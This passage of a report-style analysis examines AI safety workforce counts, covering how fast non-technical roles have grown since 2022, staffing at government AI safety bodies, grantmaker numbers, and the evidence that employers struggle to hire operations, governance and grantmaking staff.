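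Hazell's narrower range is harder to reconcile with these figures. Coefficient Giving and Longview have 53 people in their AI teams. Manifund counts three more at the OpenAI Foundation, two at Schmidt Sciences and one each at two small funds, which brings the total to 60 without counting anyone at Astralis or Macroscopic. Either some of the 53 are programme leaders and advisers, whom Hazell put in his wider range, or 60 had become too low by November.

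### Part-time grantmakers

Some funders rely mainly on people who have other jobs. Manifund's table lists ten FTEs for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, who are the staff of the company that runs its grant process. Twelve part-time recommenders evaluated the applications in 2026. Around 40 other people, called Speculators, can each approve faster grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Lightcone Commons, a newer, similar fund, has two FTEs in the table and fifteen part-time evaluators.

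That makes about 67 part-time grantmakers at two funds, more than the top of Hazell's narrower range for the whole world. If each spent ten working days a year on grantmaking, they would add only about three FTEs. The OECD recommends excluding people who spend less than a tenth of the year (about 20 working days) on research from both headcounts and FTE totals, and applying the same rule to grantmaking would exclude all 67 if they worked ten days each.

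Counting the fifteen evaluators at Lightcone Commons by name would also count some people twice. One of them, Lowe Lundin, is the only full-time employee of the Transformative AI Fund, where Manifund counts him as one FTE. Some of the others work at research or advocacy organisations that McAleese included.

The amount a funder gives away doesn't indicate how many people it employs. Manifund expects the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund to give $40 million in 2026 with about one FTE, and its own platform to give $8 million with about two. Coefficient Giving would need 25 people to distribute $1 billion at the first rate and 250 at the second.

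Manifund's table is incomplete. The digest describes other funders, including the Future of Life Institute and the incubator Halcyon Futures, but doesn't estimate their staff numbers. The table also omits a joint programme of two American government agencies, though its officials assess proposals for research on making AI systems more reliable and easier to control.

Still, grantmakers add little to the size of the field. Adding Hazell's 30 to 60 to a total of 1,100 raises it by 3% to 5%. Adding all 140 FTEs in Manifund's estimate would raise it to 1,240, but McAleese already counted 15 FTEs at Coefficient Giving under its old name, Open Philanthropy. If Manifund's 75 for Coefficient Giving includes the same people, the combined total is 1,225.

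## How fast non-technical roles have grown since 2023

McAleese counted 86 non-technical FTEs in AI safety in September 2022 and 489 in September 2025. This almost sixfold increase, which would make governance, policy and advocacy the fastest-growing part of the field, probably overstates the growth. He counted researchers in 2022 but organisations' staff in 2025, and his second search was wider. Some of the 489 were therefore probably already working in 2022, in jobs or at organisations that he had left out.

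### Where the other 403 FTEs came from

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists each organisation's founding year, which distinguishes organisations that didn't exist in 2022 from those that existed but weren't on the earlier list. McAleese didn't publish this split, so the figures below come from matching the rows of his two non-technical tables.

| Group | Organisations | FTEs in 2022 count | FTEs in 2025 count | Change |
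|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| On both lists | 12 | 76 | 166 | +90 |
| Founded by 2022, listed only in 2025 | 13 | – | 128 | +128 |
| Founded in 2023 or later | 20 | – | 195 | +195 |
| "Other" researchers, listed only in 2022 | – | 10 | – | −10 |
| Total | 45 | 86 | 489 | +403 |

The 195 FTEs at new organisations are the best evidence of growth, because organisations such as the European AI Office had no staff before they were created. The exception is MIRI, which is listed as a new advocacy group but is an older institute that moved from technical research to advocacy.

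The 128 FTEs at older organisations are much weaker evidence of growth. The largest of these employers are The Future Society with 18, the AI Objectives Institute with 16, and the AI Now and Ada Lovelace institutes with 15 each. All four existed in 2022, but the earlier count includes none of their staff. AI Now dates from 2017 and Ada from 2018, so McAleese may well have known of them and left them out on purpose. Both mostly study how AI affects society now, which didn't fit his 2022 focus on existential risk, but his looser 2025 rule included them.

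McAleese put all ten of the Center for AI Safety's people in the technical table in 2022. In 2025 he listed five as technical and five as advocates, so the non-technical count rose by five while the centre's total stayed the same.

The 12 organisations on both lists added a net 90 FTEs. The Centre for the Governance of AI added 30, growing from 10 to 40. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence added 21, Epoch AI 16, CSET and Open Philanthropy 10 each, and the Future of Life Institute 6. Rethink Priorities lost 3, and the other five organisations didn't change.

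At least two of these increases look more like changes of definition than new hires. CSET already had 20 to 30 people around its core researchers in 2022, so McAleese's 2025 figure of 20 may not reflect any growth. He has also accepted that his new figure for the Leverhulme Centre may be too high. The other ten organisations almost doubled, from 62 FTEs to 121, but part of that increase could be support staff, whom he tried to exclude in 2022 but not in 2025.

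Epoch's growth is easier to believe because Green-Lowe found 22 staff there in 2025, close to McAleese's 25 FTEs across both tables.

### Between twofold and sixfold

The growth rate depends mostly on how many people the 13 older organisations employed in 2022. McAleese's tables don't give that number, so the only option is to try different assumptions.

If all 13 organizations had already reached their 2025 size, the 2022 total should have been 86 + 128 = 214, and the field grew 2.3-fold instead of 5.7-fold. But five of them probably had not finished hiring by September 2022, since three were founded that year and two in 2021. These five have 47 of the 128 FTEs.

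A middle assumption is that the 13 grew as fast as the organisations on both lists, which had 2.2 times as many FTEs in 2025 as in 2022. The 13 would then have had about 59 FTEs in 2022, bringing that year's total to 145.

| Assumption about 2022 | FTEs in 2022 | Growth to 489 | Average yearly growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| McAleese's list was complete | 86 | 5.7-fold | 78% |
| The 13 older organisations grew as fast as those on both lists | 145 | 3.4-fold | 50% |
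| The 13 had already reached their 2025 size | 214 | 2.3-fold | 32% |
| So had CSET and the Leverhulme Centre | 245 | 2.0-fold | 26% |

The first row is almost certainly wrong, because the 13 organisations did exist. The second is probably somewhat too high, because the rate used there includes the doubtful increases at CSET and the Leverhulme Centre. A rise of between two and three and a half times fits the tables best. That is still fast, but it would mean the published figures greatly exaggerate the percentage growth.

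One other indicator is closer to the high figure. In 2022, McAleese found about 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar, and by 2025 there were more than 300, nearly seven times as many. But researchers choose their own tags, so a law professor who had studied algorithms for a decade might have added this one in 2024 because the phrase had become common, without changing her work.

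### Technical roles over the same period

McAleese's technical total rose from 277 to 604, or 2.2-fold, and his technical list widened too. The same matching gives:

| Group | Change in non-technical FTEs | Change in technical FTEs |
|---|---:|---:|
| On both lists | +90 | +56 |
| Founded by 2022, listed only in 2025 | +128 | +143 |
| Founded in 2023 or later | +195 | +238 |
| Closed since 2022 or dropped from the list | 0 | −30 |
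| "Other" researchers, listed only in 2022 | −10 | −80 |
| Total change | +403 | +327 |

Matching two of the technical rows required judgement. The 2025 row for the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer is matched here with the 2022 row for the Carnegie Mellon laboratory he runs. The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague is counted on both lists, although the 2025 table dates it to 2023.

The 143 technical FTEs at older but newly listed employers include 20 at MATS, 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety and 18 at Constellation. If every employer in that group had already reached its 2025 size in 2022, technical roles grew only 1.4-fold. That estimate is probably too low, because it counts some people twice in the 2022 total. For example, McAleese's 80 "Other" researchers in 2022 included SERI MATS participants. Leaving out all 80 would raise the estimate to 1.8-fold.

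Non-technical work therefore grew faster than technical work in both calculations. It grew 5.7-fold against 2.2-fold in the published figures, and 2.3-fold against 1.4- to 1.8-fold with the older organisations added back, which makes the gap much narrower.

Sorting by job instead of by employer would probably widen the gap again. Apart Research grew from four FTEs to 30, which accounts for 26 of the 56 extra FTEs at technical organisations on both lists. Kidd classes Apart as a field-building organisation. If most of its new people run events or support other researchers, nearly half of the growth at established technical employers was not in technical research. Among the other organisations in that group, Anthropic gained 25 FTEs in the tables and the Center for Human-Compatible AI lost 15, though one of the Center's own staff has disputed that fall.

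### The problem with the growth curves

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* also graphs the field's growth since 2010. McAleese reports yearly growth of 21% in technical FTEs and about 30% in non-technical FTEs. He calculated these rates by assuming that each organisation had been its 2025 size in every year since it was founded, not by comparing his two counts.

Under this assumption, Google DeepMind had ten governance staff in 2010, the year it was founded, and the Centre for the Governance of AI had 40 FTEs in 2018, four times as many as McAleese himself counted there in 2022. Adding up the non-technical rows by founding year gives these totals:

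| Year | Non-technical FTEs implied by the assumption |
|---|---:|
| 2010 | 10 |
| 2014 | 49 |
| 2018 | 182 |
| 2022 | 294 |
| 2025 | 489 |

The figure for 2022 is more than three times the 86 that McAleese counted at the time. A commenter called Daniel, who remembered the field in 2015, thought the technical graph was also too high for that year. It showed about 50 people, and he would have guessed at most 30. McAleese agreed and suggested that a more realistic model would start each organisation at one FTE and let it grow steadily, much as he had done in 2022.

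Overstating past headcounts makes recent growth look slower. The graph shows a rise of only two thirds in three years, from 294 to 489, all of it from organisations founded since 2022. It can't show the 30 FTEs that the Centre for the Governance of AI appears to have gained, because they are assumed to have been there already in 2018. Comparing the two counts suggests that governance has grown faster than technical safety, but a reader who studied the graphs concluded that it was growing more slowly, even in the last three years.

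Applying the 2022 method to the non-technical table would give about 145 FTEs for 2022. This matches the middle assumption in the earlier table and again means 3.4-fold growth. The match isn't independent evidence, since both calculations start from the same 2025 figures and use assumptions to estimate earlier years.

A second flaw in the non-technical curve is that McAleese writes that a linear model fits the data well and describes growth of approximately 30% a year, but a straight line can't have a constant percentage growth rate. A line from 10 FTEs in 2010 to 489 in 2025 adds about 32 FTEs every year, which is 65% growth for a field of 49 FTEs, 11% at 294 and less than 7% at 489.

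The 30% may be the average compound rate between the first and last counts, because growing from 10 to 489 in 15 years requires 30% a year. If so, it depends heavily on the first count, which is DeepMind's present governance team counted as if it existed in 2010. Starting from the 49 FTEs of 2014 would lower the rate to 23%.

Organisations that have closed could also distort the curve. The technical table has a column for closures, but the non-technical table doesn't, and the non-technical table omits the Center for AI Policy (CAIP). A complete history would show CAIP's jobs appearing and then mostly disappearing.

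The choice of starting point matters even more over longer periods. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes growth of 3000% in eight years, from a few dozen people working full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. McAleese's assumption implies 224 technical and non-technical FTEs in 2017, which would make growth to his 2025 total about fivefold instead of thirtyfold. A few dozen is probably closer to the true 2017 number, but it may cover a narrower group than the 2025 total, which includes campaigners, officials and researchers.

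### Which kinds of organisation are new

Sorting the 2025 table by both label and founding year shows where the new employers are:

| McAleese's label | FTEs in 2025 | At organisations founded in 2023 or later | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Governance | 223 | 111 | 50% |
| Research | 161 | 32 | 20% |
| Advocacy | 79 | 46 | 58% |
| Forecasting, whistleblower support and watchdog | 26 | 6 | 23% |
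| Total | 489 | 195 | 40% |

New organisations appear to employ half of all governance staff, or 111 FTEs. Of these, 85 are in three government bodies: the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The other 26 are at new organisations outside government, whose share of their category is about the same as new research organisations' share of theirs. Most new employers since 2023 are government offices or campaign groups, and few are think tanks.

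The three government bodies also account for most of the acceleration that McAleese sees around 2023. Organisations founded in 2023 have 88 FTEs and those founded in 2024 have 96, compared with an average of about 24 per founding year over the preceding 12 years. Government bodies account for 35 of the 88 and 50 of the 96. Without these bodies, the non-technical total for 2025 falls to 404, or 1.9 times the 2022 total of 214, which includes the older organisations. A good part of the growth therefore came from a few government decisions, and extrapolating from it would be risky because the EU is unlikely to found a body like the AI Office every year.

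### Staff at the three government bodies

The European AI Office has published or confirmed several staff numbers, but some are plans and others count people in post. In May 2024 the European Commission announced that the office would employ more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A year after the launch, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* described a team of more than 100 experts. An opinion article in the European Business Review, apparently written earlier, put the staff at about 85, of whom around 30 were implementing the AI Act.

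The number then rose to more than 125, according to the European Commission, which includes technology specialists, administrative assistants, lawyers, policy specialists and economists in that figure. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of that year. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to hire 53 more, partly to centralise enforcement of the law.

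By mid-2026 the office had just over 140 staff. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, gave that number in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. The office had taken about two years to reach the size announced for its first day. Using the 2024 announcement as the baseline shows no growth, while using 85 staff shows an increase of about 65%. At the end of July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding another 38 people to monitor AI companies.

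Virkkunen also said that over 40 of the 140 worked in the AI safety unit and that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. McAleese's figure of 50 FTEs is less than half of the whole office, but more than its safety unit had a year later. He may have included some lawyers from the regulation and compliance unit. Leaving out much of the office was reasonable because it also has units for robotics and promoting innovation.

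The safety unit's staff are harder to classify as technical or non-technical. A cybersecurity specialist who checks whether a company's risk report meets the legal requirements uses her technical training, but she isn't researching how to make AI systems safe, so a technical-only count would probably leave her out.

Britain's AI Security Institute claimed more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026, twice McAleese's figure for 2025. An apparently older text from the institute mentions over 30, so its technical staff has probably at least tripled since then. The institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams but doesn't give their size, and there are no comparable figures for growth on the policy side.

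Outside reports of the institute's total staff differ. The European Business Review article gave over 150. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express, gives roughly 100, which would leave almost nobody for policy or operations if the institute's own count of technical staff is right. The reporter may have used the technical figure for the whole staff. Subtracting 100 technical staff from a total of 150 would suggest about 50 others, but that would be little more than a guess because the two numbers come from different dates.

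In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's job board listed eight openings, all under research or technology teams, including an engineering lead and a senior software engineer. None was for a policy or operations post, which suggests that the institute was still looking mainly for technical people. Eight advertisements from one employer can't show the mix of jobs across the field, and several only invited people to express an interest.

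More money is coming, but it may not go to staff. The institute has £66 million a year, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the government would invest another £120 million. The institute also funds outside research through over £15 million in grants, so its budget can grow much faster than its payroll.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. CAISI therefore had at most 33 people if the British total was 100, or 49 if it was 150. McAleese's figure of ten FTEs is consistent with both limits, but they don't confirm it.

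CAISI is labelled as governance, but most of its ten staff probably belong in the technical table if sorted by job. They test frontier models, and their head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. Some of the 40 people in the European safety unit might also count as technical. Moving all ten people at CAISI and 21 from the European unit (just over half) would reduce the non-technical FTEs at organisations founded since 2023 from 195 to 164. This is a rough illustration, since some of those people enforce rules or write standards.

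CAISI's budget doesn't suggest that it has grown much. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the centre received $10 million in each of the three fiscal years up to 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told Congress that experts in testing AI models were hard to recruit because private companies pay them more. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported that it was tiny, had no permanent leader and had lost some staff.

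### Advocacy groups and company policy teams

The advocacy rows can't be used to measure growth since 2022 because that year's table was meant to exclude advocates. Of McAleese's nine advocacy organisations, only the Future of Life Institute had a non-technical row in 2022, with four FTEs. Comparing that with the 79 advocacy FTEs of 2025 would give a misleading increase of about twentyfold.

PauseAI and ControlAI were both founded in 2023 and had 20 and 10 FTEs respectively by 2025. Together they account for almost two thirds of the 46 FTEs at new advocacy organisations. Encode AI, whose seven FTEs are counted under governance, was founded in 2020, so its staff fall into the group whose 2022 size is unknown.

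His table also leaves out several groups that were lobbying in 2025, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, the AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project. The AI Policy Network began lobbying Congress only in early 2024, so at least some of the missing jobs were new. Advocacy has probably grown by more than the 46 FTEs suggest, though not all the jobs lasted. CAIP went from three staff at its launch to ten in 2025, and then to almost none.

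The tables show no growth in policy staff at AI companies. McAleese gave OpenAI and DeepMind ten governance FTEs each in both 2022 and 2025. It would be surprising if neither team had grown while the companies expanded so quickly. The 2022 figures were little more than guesses, and McAleese more likely repeated them for lack of better information. The tables don't include Anthropic's policy staff in either year.

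Errors in these rows make non-technical growth look slower than it was, while the 13 newly listed organisations make it look faster. The newly listed organisations probably have the larger effect, because the three missing advocacy groups and the company teams would need to have added well over 100 FTEs since 2022 to offset it.

### Training organisations

The best recent evidence of rapid hiring comes from BlueDot Impact. 80,000 Hours described BlueDot's team as seven people in the spring of 2026, which fits Manifund's report that the team grew from six to 20 in the six months to November. That growth added only 14 people, though.

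MATS has grown from a part-time project run by Stanford students into an organisation with 20 FTEs in 2025. Thomas Kwa commented on McAleese's first count that he thought the programme had about 31 fellows and six mentors in summer 2022, less than a third of a present cohort. McAleese's 2022 tables had no row for MATS staff, and the 2025 row is in the technical table, so the non-technical total includes none of this growth. Horizon and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which 80,000 Hours names as providers of policy fellowships, are in neither table.

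Training programmes mostly prepare people for research. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 fellows for other work, according to 80,000 Hours. Non-research fellows would therefore make up about 13% of the total, while non-technical staff made up 45% of McAleese's 2025 total. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because some of the 2,000 may be studying governance. But if all of them went into research, organisations would have to hire most new advocacy and operations staff from outside these programmes to maintain those roles' share of the field.

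According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot has reached now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If the field still had only 1,100 FTEs in 2026, around nine in ten would be BlueDot graduates, which can't be right because many people joined the field before BlueDot started in 2021. Either the workforce grew a good deal after September 2025, or BlueDot counts jobs that McAleese's search missed, such as those of university researchers and company engineers, in which case the difference wouldn't show that the field had grown.

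## Which roles employers report as hard to fill

The number of non-technical jobs in AI safety has probably at least doubled since 2022, yet employers still say they can't find the right people for some of them. The evidence for these shortages is weaker than for the headcounts and comes mostly from one set of interviews, one review of published material, and one foundation's statements about its own hiring. None of these sources gives a vacancy rate, the share of posts that are unfilled, which is a standard measure of a labour shortage.

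### Senior researchers

John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS chose the employers from its own knowledge of the field and included foundations, think tanks, AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety companies and government bodies. Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study, and he doesn't say how many of the 23 described each problem.

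The clearest shortage was of senior researchers who can supervise others. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the supervision gets worse, so an organisation might have the money to hire six juniors but only enough supervision for two. It then competes with other organisations for experienced researchers who need little guidance. Promising juniors who aren't hired don't get the experience that would make them senior.

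Because supervision is scarce, a poor hire wastes a supervisor's time as well as a salary, so employers rely most on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. They learn less from degrees, interviews or even publications. Some larger organisations could have absorbed more people, but their internal headcount rules prevented it.

Published headcounts can't confirm the shortage of senior researchers, because they don't separate senior from junior staff. If the field added several hundred junior researchers, a technical-only count would rise while supervision became scarcer. Research managers could take over some of the supervision, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes them as particularly hard to find. Whether that is a shortage of technical staff depends on whether a count classifies research managers as technical.

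The interviews are a poor guide to non-technical roles. Teichman concentrated on technical work and held fewer interviews about governance, though he does not say how many. His report has no findings about finance staff, event organisers or lobbyists.

The interviewees mostly said that governance candidates lacked the combination of policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. People learn much of this only by doing the work, so employers recommended placements in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. These answers are evidence of a gap in candidates' skills, but governance organisations may still be filling their posts.

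Employers also reported growing demand for "Amplifiers", MATS's name for people who help a field expand by facilitating research, managing projects across organisations, or turning technical work into action. Teichman later commented that many governance roles broadly fit this type. Many field-builders and research managers would fit it too, so the demand doesn't correspond to any single role in a headcount.

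MATS wrote the report, an update of one from 2024, partly to help training programmes like its own prepare candidates. When a reader asked how well the earlier predictions had held up, Teichman had not formally checked, but his impression was that they were right in direction. The question matters most for the new report's forecasts, such as employers' expectation that they would need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of that work.

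### Operations, field-building, governance and leadership

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* covers more roles, but its evidence is less direct. In late April 2026 the reviewer, who was new to the field, collected posts and documents from roughly the previous three years. The review also draws on five unpublished interviews with senior operations professionals and on informal conversations. The table separates these kinds of evidence.

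| Role | Published evidence | Unpublished or anecdotal evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | At least three forum posts in April 2026 about difficulty hiring operations staff and field-builders | Five interviews; reports of openings with hundreds of applicants | Any count of unfilled posts |
| Field-building | The same posts | The reviewer's own experience of entering the field | Any count of unfilled posts |
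| Governance | A 2023 post on the researchers that employers wanted | Newer data on demand for technical and political experience | Almost all current information on hiring needs |
| Leadership | A 2024 survey about effective altruism in general | Reports of a few long searches for a leader | Systematic data on supply and demand |
| Founders | Nothing solid | Posts based on personal experience | Whether incubators struggle to find founders |

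The review relies on the MATS interviews for much of its account of senior researchers, so it isn't independent of them. The reviewer warns that the section on grantmakers draws heavily on posts by Coefficient Giving's staff, and the other sections on material from MATS and Ryan Kidd.

Operations posts are among the hardest to fill, according to the review, though employers can typically find accountants and lawyers outside the field. The five interviews and other unpublished data suggest that the scarcest people are heads of operations and chiefs of staff. Without one, an organisation may be unable to grow, because nobody can run recruitment or set up systems for a larger staff. Employers want someone both experienced and committed to the organisation's mission, but anecdotally they mostly find committed juniors or senior people without that commitment.

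Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* partly supports this account. The foundation describes leadership capacity as an increasingly important constraint. But it also says hiring people into roles such as chief of staff has helped, so at least one employer has managed to fill such roles.

On field-building, the reviewer claimed that there are close to no pools of experienced candidates outside the AI safety community. When a commenter questioned this, the reviewer explained that such people exist but are hard to reach, because they don't share a professional community and their job titles probably don't contain the word "fieldbuilding". Another commenter disagreed, saying that the environmental, labour and voter registration movements, among others, have tens of thousands of people doing such work, and that employers might be looking in the wrong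 places. On either view, the problem is more that employers struggle to find experienced people than that too few exist, although a union organiser would still have to learn a lot about AI safety before advising anyone on a career in it.

Kairos has had some success in hiring field-builders. It doubled in size in six months in 2026, then advertised ten more roles in events, support for university groups, incubation and special projects. It had only three employees until that spring, so the doubling probably took few hires, and filling the ten roles will be harder.

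Governance roles have the least public evidence. The reviewer found "close to zero" information about hiring needs at policy and governance organisations and was less certain about this area than about any other. The most comprehensive source was a 2023 post in which Sam Clarke suggested that non-profits, think tanks and AI companies needed researchers who could develop a valuable research agenda. The newer, unpublished data suggest a need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators.

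Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a job advertisement from May 2026, fits the newer data. For its US policy work, the foundation sought people such as a technical specialist who could work with Washington policymakers, a coalition-building expert and a campaign strategist. But this is one employer hiring people to fund policy work, and think tanks or campaign groups may need a different mix. Neither MATS nor the review gives separate figures for lobbyists or communicators, so little employer data supports the claim that advocates are hard to hire.

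The reviewer's intuition is that the field is probably short of leaders. Some vacancies may go unnoticed because a researcher steps in as director out of duty when the search for a new one fails. This would move one person from research to management in a count by job, but wouldn't change a count by employer. Respondents to the 2024 survey ranked leadership and strategy as the most valuable skills to recruit for, but the survey covered effective altruism as a whole, and AI safety organisations might have answered differently.

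Coefficient Giving makes a stronger claim about founders. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that the foundation and other funders don't receive promising applications for most of the activities they would like to see. This is good evidence that the foundation wants more projects than promising applicants propose, but weaker evidence that the field lacks potential founders, because some people may have different projects in mind or not know what the foundation wants.

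### Hundreds of applicants for one job

According to the review's anecdotal evidence, many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. This can happen when a job has several requirements that few people meet at once.

Suppose 300 people apply to be head of operations at a policy institute in Washington. One in ten has run operations at a senior level, one in ten of those knows the field well, and a third of the remaining candidates can work in Washington:

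- Applicants: 300
- With senior experience: 30
- Who also know the field: 3
- Who can also work in Washington: 1

If the institute did not require knowledge of the field, it would have ten candidates. The fractions are invented, but they show why a long list of applicants is weak evidence against a shortage, and why the size of the shortage depends on the employer's requirements.

Location and citizenship matter most in governance roles. People who work on US policy usually have to live in Washington or spend much of their time there, and people who work on EU policy probably have to live in Brussels. Some public bodies accept only citizens or people with a security clearance, and some government jobs require a degree in law or policy. These requirements could exclude an analyst in Nairobi who has all the skills the work requires.

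Pay probably matters too, though there is less evidence for it. Organisers of university AI safety groups are natural candidates for field-building jobs, but most want to become researchers, partly because technical jobs typically pay better. *Operations Coordinator/Associate*, an advertisement for a post at a large philanthropic funder, offers $124,000 to $143,000 but requires on-site work in San Francisco or Washington. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving says it encourages its grantees to consider larger budgets, including for higher salaries to compete for top talent. It presumably thinks some of them lose candidates over pay.

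A large number of applications per hire isn't a sign of a shortage either. *From job posting to hire*, an account by an effective-giving charity outside AI safety, reports 424 applications for four advertised roles. The charity had planned to hire two people but found enough suitable candidates to hire three, or one for every 141 applications. The process took about 160 hours of staff time.

Employers may also reject people who could do the job. The review points out that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict performance only moderately well, and that staff who receive thousands of fellowship applications have very little time for each. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also leave places unfilled. At least a few governance fellowships have done the same, which could mean that too few applicants met the basic requirements or that the selectors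 missed some who did.

The reliance on personal recommendations described in the MATS interviews could make such mistakes more common. A hospital's head of finance may have excellent references, but probably none from anyone a safety organisation knows.

### Entry programmes that favour researchers

Chris Clay argued in 2025 that the field worsens its shortage of non-researchers because almost all its entry programmes train researchers. He had completed a selective pre-university fellowship and then spent six months applying to other programmes without success.

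Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety, including governance, but knew of only three for non-researchers, each of which accepted at most 2% of applicants. He also cited a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, probably the same one as in the 2026 review, in which the most valuable skills to recruit for were leadership, policy expertise and media engagement. Most of the people he spoke to agreed with him that recruiting for non-research roles mattered more at the time, but they disagreed about which roles.

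Clay described three ways research programmes shape the rest of the workforce. They filter people by research ability, so someone who just misses a research fellowship may leave the field even if they would have been outstanding at advocacy. They signal to newcomers that research is the normal way in. They also give their graduates an advantage when applying for other jobs. In his example, a researcher who came through MATS competes for a senior management post with an experienced technology manager who has an MBA and recently became interested in AI safety. Clay thought many employers would see the researcher as more committed to the mission, even if the manager had spent a lot of spare time on it.

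Clay spent about 30 hours on the subject and rated his confidence as medium or lower. His figures show that non-researchers have few programmes to choose from and that many people want to enter them, but not how many jobs would be available to graduates if the programmes had more places.

The most detailed reply came from an experienced hiring manager, who would choose the researcher in Clay's example. The manager had taught technical people to manage others, but couldn't teach an outsider enough about the technical work to set good priorities. A former civil servant who agreed had once taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation, and all of them dropped out. These replies are persuasive for jobs that involve supervising technical work, but apply much less to a head of operations or a lobbyist, who can do the job well without being able to judge an experiment.

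The hiring manager also disputed Clay's claim that all seven of the survey's most sought-after skills relate to management or communications. The manager replied that strategy and government expertise are neither, and that the field already puts considerable effort into training people for government work. As for commitment, the manager had hired several people who looked less aligned with effective altruism than either of Clay's applicants. Of four such hires, two or three might have been passed over if the person reading their applications hadn't recognised what made them stand out. The manager admitted that MATS graduates do have one advantage, because employers know what doing well there looks like.

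Another reader suggested a fellowship that would place beginners in operations jobs at several organisations. The reader thought one reason none existed was that poor operations work can damage the whole organisation, whereas a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time. Clay had heard the same from employers, who were reluctant to take on inexperienced operations staff.

Some programmes have since opened other routes. The 2026 reviewer entered field-building through a six-month track of the Astra Fellowship. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement for junior grantmakers, who help lead grant investigations and plan new projects. These routes are still exceptions, since programmes were expected to train far more researchers than other staff in 2026.

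### Coefficient Giving's search for grantmakers

Hazell estimates that there are perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, but more has been written about hiring them than about hiring for most other non-technical roles, much of it by one employer, Coefficient Giving. In spring 2026, it set out to hire at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists for its work on AI and biological risks, with a deadline of 17 May. It said its biggest bottleneck was people, not funding.

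Four days before the deadline, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the foundation's AI governance and policy team and posts as lukeprog, published *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He reported that the foundation had extended the deadline to 24 May because it had received too few applications. He wrote that the foundation routinely hires fewer people than planned in a round, and that when a strong candidate turns down an offer, it often ends up with one fewer grantmaker. He expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year that would otherwise usually go unspent for another year.

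The blogger Scott Alexander, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that willing people were scarce. He had earlier asked Hazell why funders didn't hire some of the many bright young people who wanted such jobs, and Hazell had answered that the people who were hard to find were relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Alexander argued that if funders required that much experience, the shortage was no surprise, and they should state the requirement in their advertisements. Otherwise, he said, thousands of capable people would put effort into applications that had no chance. This was the main reason he no longer urged suitable friends to apply.

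Muehlhauser replied that only some jobs, mainly senior and specialist ones, required several years of experience. Generalist grantmaking jobs often suited people straight out of university, and he named four colleagues hired at about that stage who had directed large sums within 18 months. A reader later remarked that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser added that the foundation could hire only so many beginners before it needed more experienced managers. Hazell also said grantmakers needn't be senior, though senior people were scarcer. But being bright and young wasn't enough, because many such applicants lacked other traits the work requires.

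Alexander is partly right, according to the replies. The foundation doesn't require long experience for every post, but it can't take on many beginners without experienced people to manage them. MATS found much the same problem at research organisations.

The Coefficient Giving advertisement supports Muehlhauser's account of the junior posts. It sets no minimum years of experience for generalists, offers at least $151,800 a year at the lowest level, allows remote work for many posts, and encourages people who doubt their qualifications to apply. Pay and location therefore seem less likely to explain this shortage than the one in operations. Lack of knowledge of the field seems to be the bigger barrier. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that it is hard to get hired without a strong combination of AI safety knowledge and professional experience, and that there is no well-developed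 training route. The article isn't independent of the foundation, however, because Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the writer.

In June a commenter posted what was said to be this round's rejection email, which put the number of applications at over 1,500. The figure is unconfirmed and includes applicants for the biosecurity jobs. It seems hard to reconcile with an extension for lack of applications, unless many people applied late or too few applied for particular roles. Ten hires would mean over 150 applications per hire, about the same as at the effective-giving charity, but the total doesn't show whether enough of the applicants were suitable. According to the email, successful candidates tended to have meaningful earlier contact with AI safety, biosecurity or a related field.

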